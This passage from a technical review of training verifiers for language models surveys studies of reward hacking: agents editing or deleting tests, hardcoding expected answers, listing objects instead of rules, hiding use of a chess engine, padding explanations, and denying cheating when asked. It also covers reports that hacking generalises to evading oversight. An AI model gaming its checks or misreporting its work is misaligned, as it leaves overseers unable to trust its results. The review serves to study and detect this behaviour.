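The scorers that held up in these training experiments had a low false positive rate on the outputs that the models actually produced. Programming a check can achieve this, because its author decides exactly what the program reads and can correct specific mistakes. A programmed check can still fail, as it did with the evolved programs that scheduled 3 transactions out of 300. It is also not always necessary, since models did not exploit xVerify, a learned judge. When the answer is known and has a simple form, a program is the most dependable scorer. When equivalent answers can look very different, a carefully tested judge with access to the reference answer may do better.

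These experiments don't show how much the binary reward contributes by itself. Measuring that would require training models against both a graded and a pass-or-fail version of the same programmed check, which neither study did.

### A graded search with a pass-or-fail ending

A project can use one measure to guide its search and another to accept the result. In their work on Kakeya sets, Georgiev and colleagues used a graded score for the search and a pass-or-fail check for acceptance. The points in this problem have three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction. The problem is to make such a set as small as possible.

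The researchers wanted a construction that worked for infinitely many primes, so AlphaEvolve evolved programs that built a set for any given prime. Each program's score was the average size of its sets, relative to the size of the space, over many large primes. The search could use this score to compare two constructions even when neither was the best possible, but the score could not prove that a construction worked for untested primes.

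When a construction did well over a large range of primes, the researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, and asked for an exact formula for the size of the set, with a proof. One construction in three dimensions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The size of the set is at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points. The researchers compared such formulas with the sizes they had computed for several primes. Agreement gave them some confidence in a proof, but a formula can fit every tested prime and still be wrong for others. To be certain, in one case they used AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, to translate Deep Think's argument into Lean, which checks every step. The result was only a small improvement on earlier work, since the p³ and p² terms were already known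 and only the remainder was new.

This arrangement limits the damage that a flaw in the graded score can do. A construction that was small only for the tested primes would have scored well and could have misled AlphaEvolve's search for a long time, but no valid proof could have shown that it was small for the other primes. AlphaEvolve also chose which programs to keep without using Lean's verdict, so the programs could not evolve to exploit a flaw in Lean. But AlphaProof did have to produce something that Lean would accept, so the final result depends on Lean rarely accepting invalid proofs and on the formal theorem matching what the researchers meant.

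The researchers could use the Lean check in three dimensions only because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained every result it needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula for the size of the set, so the researchers could not compare the claim with their computed sizes. They checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

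## How are pass-or-fail checks themselves exploited?

A search can exploit a pass-or-fail check in two ways. It can interfere with the check, for example by editing the tests, or it can find an output that passes without achieving the aim. Keeping the check where the search can't alter it prevents the first, but only a better check will prevent the second.

### Interfering with the check

Interference with the checks is mainly a problem with coding agents, which can edit files and run commands, sometimes in the same environment as the tests that score them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that overwrite tests, replace scoring functions, delete the lines that would make a test fail, or end a program before the tests can finish.

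METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes increasingly clear examples of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers tried to get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. When METR asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it, so they had not misunderstood the task.

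Asking a model whether it cheated is less useful. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it is exploiting a check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks where they could skip a verification step, work out the answer from nearby metadata or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that Thaman found an explicit rationale for the exploit in the reasoning behind 72% of the hacks. Thaman thinks this shows that models often regard an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore catch many of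 these hacks, though the other 28% had no such rationale.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A model can also exploit a check that it cannot tamper with. Helff and colleagues studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find the shortest rule that determines a train's direction from features such as the colour of its cars.

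The checker applies each answer to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a stored solution, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The answer passes if it marks every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound.

The simplest example has two trains. Train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But "train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west" also passes because it gets both trains right, even though it contains no rule and could not classify a third train.

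To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name, keep all the colours and other features, and run the check again. In the example, train 0 becomes T1 and train 1 becomes T2.

| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass, because T1 has a red car and T2 does not |
| Train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west | Pass | Fail, because the answer does not mention T1 |

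An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. Bérczi relabelled graphs for a similar reason. Renaming exposes answers that list specific objects instead of stating a general rule, because the listed names no longer match. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it has any one of several cars, and identified each car by name.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. Each model answered each puzzle once, with no feedback from the checker. GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the paper's table adds up to 83). Across all the models, about 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the puzzles and about 460 from the harder half.

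The next table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. Each model's score on the ordinary check would have been the sum of its real rules and its shortcuts.

| Model | Found a real rule | Gave a shortcut | Would pass the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
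| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The ordinary check would therefore rank GPT-5 nano, the smallest of these models, well above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles.

More effort helped GPT-5 mini find both real rules and shortcuts. This may be because a model with more time to think detects that its rule doesn't fit the examples and falls back on a list that does, while a model with less time submits the faulty rule. Helff and colleagues also regard shortcuts as a fallback for puzzles that are too hard, but they could not see the GPT-5 models' reasoning.

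The researchers attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because models trained without it, such as GPT-4o and Mistral's Ministral models, produced none. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's training methods are not public and the researchers had to presume which of its models used RLVR. Two Olmo-3 models that certainly used it also produced no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, produced 13.

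A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy received its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the check with new names. The two runs were otherwise identical, and the maximum reward in each was 10.

The copy trained on the ordinary check had scores that rose together on both checks until about step 250. After that, its ordinary score kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. If every answer earned either 10 points or nothing, about 35% of answers passed only because of the names. The copy trained on the stricter check had a gap near zero throughout.

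Both checks were programs that returned a pass or a fail, and the model could not alter either. They differed only in how much of the aim they covered, and that was enough to determine whether the model learned to cheat. The experiment used one small model, one kind of puzzle and apparently one run with each check, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The stricter check also has a gap. If every eastbound train has a different combination of cars, an answer could list those combinations without using any names. It would pass both checks without being a general rule. Testing the answer on new trains would expose this, as long as some of them had combinations not on the list.

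### When coding agents can see the tests

Software tests leave similar gaps, since they cover only some of the inputs a program should handle. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and change all of these files, so it could edit the tests or copy the expected answers into its program (hardcoding). The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent.

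Nine of the problems had faulty tests. In one, the program had to find any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. Many pairs are correct for the input 1, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1, so a legitimate solution would almost certainly fail. Gabor and colleagues reported the results for these nine problems separately.

| What the agent did | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
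|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests before running them, 145 sound problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a partial solution, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers, 9 faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Across 462 runs, the agents hardcoded answers in 13 and changed the tests in only one, though nothing prevented them from changing the tests. In that one run, the agent's program was correct anyway. With these 2025 models and short problems, exploiting a check as written was much more common than altering it.

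The partial solutions are harder to classify. One program from Claude Code used brute force for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones, with a comment that the answer to most of the large test cases was probably 0. Gabor and colleagues call such solutions misaligned but not reward hacking, because an agent that cannot solve a problem might submit one as its best effort. Counting them as hacks would raise Claude Code's rate on the sound problems from 2.1% to 22.8%, so the rate depends heavily on how hacking is defined.

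The high rates on the faulty problems suggest that rejecting good answers encourages cheating, as in the puzzle with the three guards. The effect could be worse in training, because GRPO would reinforce a hardcoded program that passed a faulty test and discourage the correct programs that failed it.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately uses faulty tests. It changes the tests for existing problems so that they contradict the problem statement or each other, so any model whose program passes must have cheated. According to Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%. The same models hardcoded answers on 44% and 33% of the nine faulty problems in *EVILGENIE*. Gabor and colleagues think the difference is large enough to matter despite the small sample. They suggest that models may be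 more willing to hardcode a correct answer that a test happens to require than an incorrect one.

Agents edited tests more often in ImpossibleBench than in EVILGENIE, although the ImpossibleBench instructions prohibited this. Many of these edits corrected a wrong test, so a programmer might well have wanted them had the instructions not forbidden them.

An agent can also pass a check by finding the answer somewhere else. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, agents must fix real bugs in software projects. Gabor and colleagues note that some agents had looked at future commits, which are changes the project's developers made later and can include the fix. A copied fix would pass even a perfect set of tests, but it would not show that the agent could find the bug.

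### Catching hacks

Gabor and colleagues also compared three ways to detect hacks. The first flags any program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one, since it may have been written to fit the visible tests. It flagged fourteen programs, of which seven were hacks, three were partial solutions, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The method also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed every visible and hidden test. In other cases, an agent hardcoded only a few answers and its program failed even the visible tests, so it was not flagged.

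The researchers also checked whether the test files had been changed. They found six cases on the sound problems, all from Gemini. In five, the agent had deleted the files after its program passed, apparently to tidy up. The sixth was the edited script that accompanied a correct program. This method found no edit that helped a wrong program pass, but it cannot detect hardcoding, because an agent can copy the expected answers without changing the test files.

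The third method used language models as judges. Each judge read the problem and the final program, then classified the program as a hack, a partial solution or a legitimate attempt. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors. Every judge made mistakes on the nine faulty problems, partly because the judges could not see the tests, so a program that hardcoded the answer to an incorrect test could look like an honest mistake.

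These results favour the judges, but they depend on only 12 confirmed hacks. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so a hack that every method missed would usually not be counted. Contest programs are also short and have a clear purpose. Gabor and colleagues point out that judges did substantially worse in ImpossibleBench on problems from SWE-bench, which involve much more code.

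Nobody had trained these agents against the judges, so the error rates might not hold if developers used the judges' verdicts as a reward.

### How often do current models cheat?

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines rates from both sources.

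| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
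| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be noise. Smaller ones may not be real, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average rate of 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be far worse for a company whose own tasks resemble that one scenario.

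Gray Swan also counts behavior other than exploiting checks. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using. A low rate therefore doesn't show how a model would behave in a particular training environment with its own set of tests.

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It keeps the test scenarios secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether each scenario is fair.

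How often a model hacks can depend heavily on the tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's results for OpenAI's o3, which hacked 30.4% of the time on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another.

The wording of a task can matter just as much. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the game would measure "your ability", but the model had access to Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and did not mention the engine in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning. The model played five more games without using the engine and lost them all.

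Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the engine as part of its ability. The first result would then be as much a misunderstanding as a hack, but this doesn't explain why the model didn't disclose the engine. Five games are also too few to show that the clearer wording solved the problem, because a model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. But the drop from 20 out of 20 to none is far too large to be luck, so a benchmark that left the term undefined would have recorded a very different rate.

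### Does cheating on checks spread?

A model that learns to exploit one check may learn only that trick. Or it may learn something more general, such as that passing matters more than doing the task, and then behave badly in situations unrelated to the check.

In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers tested this idea by training language models to imitate examples of reward hacking that did little harm. The models then also hacked in scenarios where this required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have noticed they were being tested, which could have affected the results. They consider the findings consistent with broader misalignment, but not proof of it.

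Discovering hacks through reinforcement learning can have a similar effect to imitating examples of them. In one experiment, a model learned from synthetic documents and then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from a real production process. Its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on every evaluation at about the time it began to hack successfully in more than 2% of attempts. Because the documents had prepared the model, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary model would develop the same way.

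The effect also differs between model families. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking develops. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect this was because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. When they instead trained models on examples of hacks, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. An experiment on one model family could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how far hacking would spread in another.

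## How much error can a training signal tolerate?

Every judge and checker makes mistakes, but some mistakes harm training far more than others. In one experiment, researchers reversed the test results for a fifth of the groups of programs a model wrote, and the model learned almost as well as with correct results. In another, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" cut a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%.

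### Errors at random

Suppose that a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, purely at random. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. If both error rates are 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.6 and training still favours right answers, only less strongly. If both rates are 50%, J is zero and the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. They describe a theoretical analysis in which a model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, and gets worse when it is negative.

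In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. Their main model, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Each time an exercise came up, there was a fixed probability that the researchers would reverse every test result for all 16 programs. They then scored the trained models on 90 other exercises, using correct test results.

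| Groups with reversed results | Best score, averaged over several runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. It improved a little even at 50% because the researchers left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for responses without a code block. The small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.0-point loss to a 1.2-point gain.

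Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at 20% the model still gets 60% of the signal, in the right direction. Errors that affect programs separately are more harmful because they change the ranking of programs within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 with no errors. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The researchers say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold or cover a checker with persistent blind spots.

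In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They added false positives and false negatives to the reward and varied the number of answers per problem. The errors left a gap in accuracy that persisted even with much more computation. If random errors only slowed learning, the extra computation should have made up for them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found false negatives more damaging than false positives.

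Gupta and Joshi report the opposite result in a code-writing experiment. With J at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Part of this conflict may come from the way GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

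J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all answers that the checker accepts. Compare a checker that accepts 40% of wrong answers with one that rejects 40% of right ones. J is 0.6 for both, but the gap in advantage depends on how hard the problem is.

| Share of answers that are right | Gap with no errors | Gap if 40% of wrong answers pass | Gap if 40% of right answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.20 | 2.53 |
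| 50% | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.53 | 1.20 |

False positives therefore weaken the signal more on hard problems, and false negatives more on easy ones. This fits the code experiment, where even clean training reached only 20.8, and it would fit GSM8K if the models got most of those problems right. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

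Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design can't settle the question because they applied each kind of error to a whole group of programs. A false-negative error on its own made every program in the group fail, and a false-positive error on its own made every program pass. Either way, GRPO had no differences in reward to compare, so swapping the two rates didn't change what the model could learn about correctness.

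### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A judge's errors usually depend on its input. In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges identified over 90% of the passes, but the smaller judge's pass predictions were correct less often.

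Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by deliberately adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| What the checker did wrong | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
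| Made random errors | Rose more slowly, to a similar level in most cases |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejected right answers written in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepted answers close to the right one | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

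The checker that rejected English began with a false negative rate close to 100%, but it did less lasting damage than the checker that accepted "python". Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by padding its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. After that, only right answers earned a reward.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models that learned them answered in different ways. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then worked through the sum as before, reaching the right answer of 79.637 in one example. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for this model. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, which was −33.054 in the same example.

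Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given to outputs containing the trigger. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in better answers. In tests with many three-token phrases, rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to die out. Exposure, described earlier, also depends on how often a model produces an exploit, but it does not distinguish a harmless verbal habit from one that replaces the real work.

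Another comparison shows why the error rate at the start is a poor guide to how training will end. A checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one caused a plateau. A one-sided version accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This version accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. It probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

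Using a perfect checker every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau. Preventing collapse required using one every second step. In most cases, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

A model's own improvement can also determine whether it exploits an error. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a reward that gives b, without checking, whenever a model calls a program correct, and r when it calls the program buggy and supplies an input that exposes the bug. If the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability p, they yield pr on average, so the model gets more reward by calling a buggy program correct when b is greater than pr.

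The main experiment used logic puzzles with the same structure. In each of four runs, bluffing initially earned about 5% more reward than an honest attempt. The model began to bluff more, but its attempts also got better, and it ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where it could have bluffed. Four control runs instead rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, and all four models ended up bluffing. Both schemes gave the same average reward at the start, but only the one that checked attempts gave more as the model improved.

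### Seven degraded scorers

To measure the harm a flawed reward does, researchers need to know the true score of every answer. They seldom know this for explanations, but Arunkumar and colleagues found a case where a program can calculate it. Their model explains the decisions of access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the target domain and the user's level of authorisation, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can try every combination to find which features determine a decision regardless of the others.

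The exact reward compares these deciding features with the ones that the model cites. Precision P is the share of cited features that matter, and recall R is the share of the deciding features that the model cites. The reward is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

less penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven degraded scorers. One checks only whether the decision is right. A "sufficiency" scorer checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and a "recall-only" scorer rewards recall but ignores precision. Neither of these two penalises citing extra, irrelevant features. Of the other four, one misreads features at random, one confuses similar features, one uses an outdated policy with a rule missing, and one relies on a language model to extract the cited features.

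Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each scorer's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie in the scorer's ratings counts as half an error.

| Explanation | Exact score | Padding ignored | Only the decision checked | Every score halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the two deciding features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
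| Cites one of them | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

These explanations form three pairs. The scorer that ignores padding ranks one pair correctly, ties on another and gets the third wrong, so its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.5. The scorer that checks only the decision ties on all three, which also gives 0.5. Its ties give no basis for choosing between explanations, whereas the scorer that ignores padding scores ten features above one. A scorer that halves every correct score keeps the ranking the same, so its selection error is zero.

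The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against each scorer. They tested it on 96 requests under policies not used in training. Its exact score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Scorer used in training | Selection error | Exact score afterwards | Steps without a signal, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
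| Outdated policy | 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Similar features confused | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | 0.865 | 26 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.04 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| 30% of features misread | 0.31 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Decision only | 0.50 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 | 75 |
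| Sufficiency | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

Training with the exact reward raised the average score to 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency scorer, the scorer gave 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, because the model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, which gives a precision of 0.375 and a true score of about 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would have missed the problem.

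The decision-only check was accurate about decisions, but it failed in a different way. The model already made nearly all the decisions correctly, so every answer in a group usually got full marks, and in 137 of the 150 steps the model had no difference in scores to learn from.

The language-model judge, a Claude Haiku model, did no measurable harm. The judge had scored the untrained model's explanations at 0.884 when the exact score was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. But it usually ranked explanations correctly, with a selection error of 0.09 on the training policies. This result comes from a single run, and the judge only had to identify the features that an explanation cited.

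Misreading 15% of features is much worse than the 15% error rate that Plesner and colleagues found tolerable. If each explanation has ten features and the errors are independent, the scorer misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

Arunkumar and colleagues also found that generous scorers do more damage than harsh ones. They estimated how much misranking reached the model by multiplying each scorer's selection error by the share of steps with a signal. For the same amount of misranking, the model lost 2.3 times as much true reward with scorers that tended to overrate explanations as with those that tended to underrate them. Training can reinforce an overrated habit, while underrating mostly wastes signal.

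The researchers repeated the experiment in different software, with eight combinations of model and settings. The sufficiency scorer again did harm in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The damage was smaller than in the original experiment, with models ending 0.017 to 0.096 below those trained on the exact reward, compared with 0.218 originally. Changing the size and precision of the trained component, the precision of the base model or the amount of training did not explain why the damage was smaller. Generous scorers again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2, though the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

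The model that had learned to pad also did so on 14 real public policies, which usually have only one or two deciding features. It cited 96.5% of those features and had the highest overall F₁ of any model (0.779), although its precision tied for the lowest. Someone choosing a model by overall F₁ would have picked the one that had learned to hack.

### Weak tests that developers actually use

The experiments so far mostly used errors that researchers designed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors that arise from MBPP's own tests. Each exercise has about three tests, and a wrong program that passes them will pass every time. A larger test set, MBPP+, has about 105 per exercise and catches many of these programs.

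Zhang trained models in five pairs of runs, with 400 steps in each run. The runs in a pair differed only in the tests that supplied the reward. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and the training set had 250 exercises. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The weak tests would count as harmless if they lowered scores on new exercises by less than 1.5 percentage points and if the share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow during training.

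Both conditions held. The models trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead on new exercises, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. This rules out a loss of 1.5 points from using the weak tests in this setting, but does not show that the loss was zero. The weak tests did make training look more successful than it was, giving rewards 8.37 points higher than the stronger tests gave.

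A quick check before training predicted which exercises would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, relative to all that passed the weak tests. The rank correlation between this figure and the exercise's share of false positives during training was 0.80. On exercises where the check had found a weakness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

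The stronger tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and judged about 48% to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The figure was 69% under Zhang's first set of rules, and it fell as more of these cases were identified.

The main patterns held for two other small models, and 800-step runs with those models showed no growth in exploitation. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, where the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points. An exploratory analysis suggested that the weak tests had slightly hurt the main model on new exercises with the same kind of weakness, but the difference was in the opposite direction in a second model.

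### Why the results differ

Zhang's false positives were persistent and all ran in one direction, so systematic errors don't always cause a plateau or a collapse. The effect seems to depend on whether one habit can trigger the error on many different prompts. The word "python" worked on every sum, and padding worked on every access policy. A weak MBPP test accepts particular wrong programs for one exercise, and learning to write them helps a model little on other exercises. On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, Zhang found 55 truly wrong programs, all different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching a new trick. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn a trick that works across many weak tests.

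The same distinction applies to false negatives. If the checker rejects a particular format, as in the arithmetic experiment, the model can stop using that format, and the error only delays learning. The model can't adapt this way when the checker would reject any reasonable way of writing the right answer to a particular problem. In results from *TinyV* (2025) that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained on mathematics scored 51.82 with such errors and 54.46 after the researchers repaired them. This modest loss remained at the end of training.

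Details of the training method can change the outcome even when the errors stay the same. Arunkumar and colleagues usually limited the size of each update to the weights. Without that limit, a run with 15% of features misread ended with an exact score of 0.083 instead of about 0.66. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study left out the usual cap on how far one update can change an answer's probability, and restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test. However, Egashira and colleagues saw similar patterns with three closely related variants of GRPO.

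How much error training can tolerate also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. In its experiments, a Llama model behaved more like Qwen after further training on mathematical text.

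## What is lost when only pass or fail counts?

A check that is always correct can still be a poor guide if it reports only pass or fail. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent had to fix a bug in how a program validated its parameters, and its edit contained a typo in an error message. A hidden test required the exact message, so the patch scored 0, the same as submitting nothing.

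If every candidate fails, a pass-or-fail check gives an evolutionary search no basis for picking one parent over another, and GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. The usual remedy is a score that distinguishes a near miss from an answer that is far from passing.

### Scoring near misses

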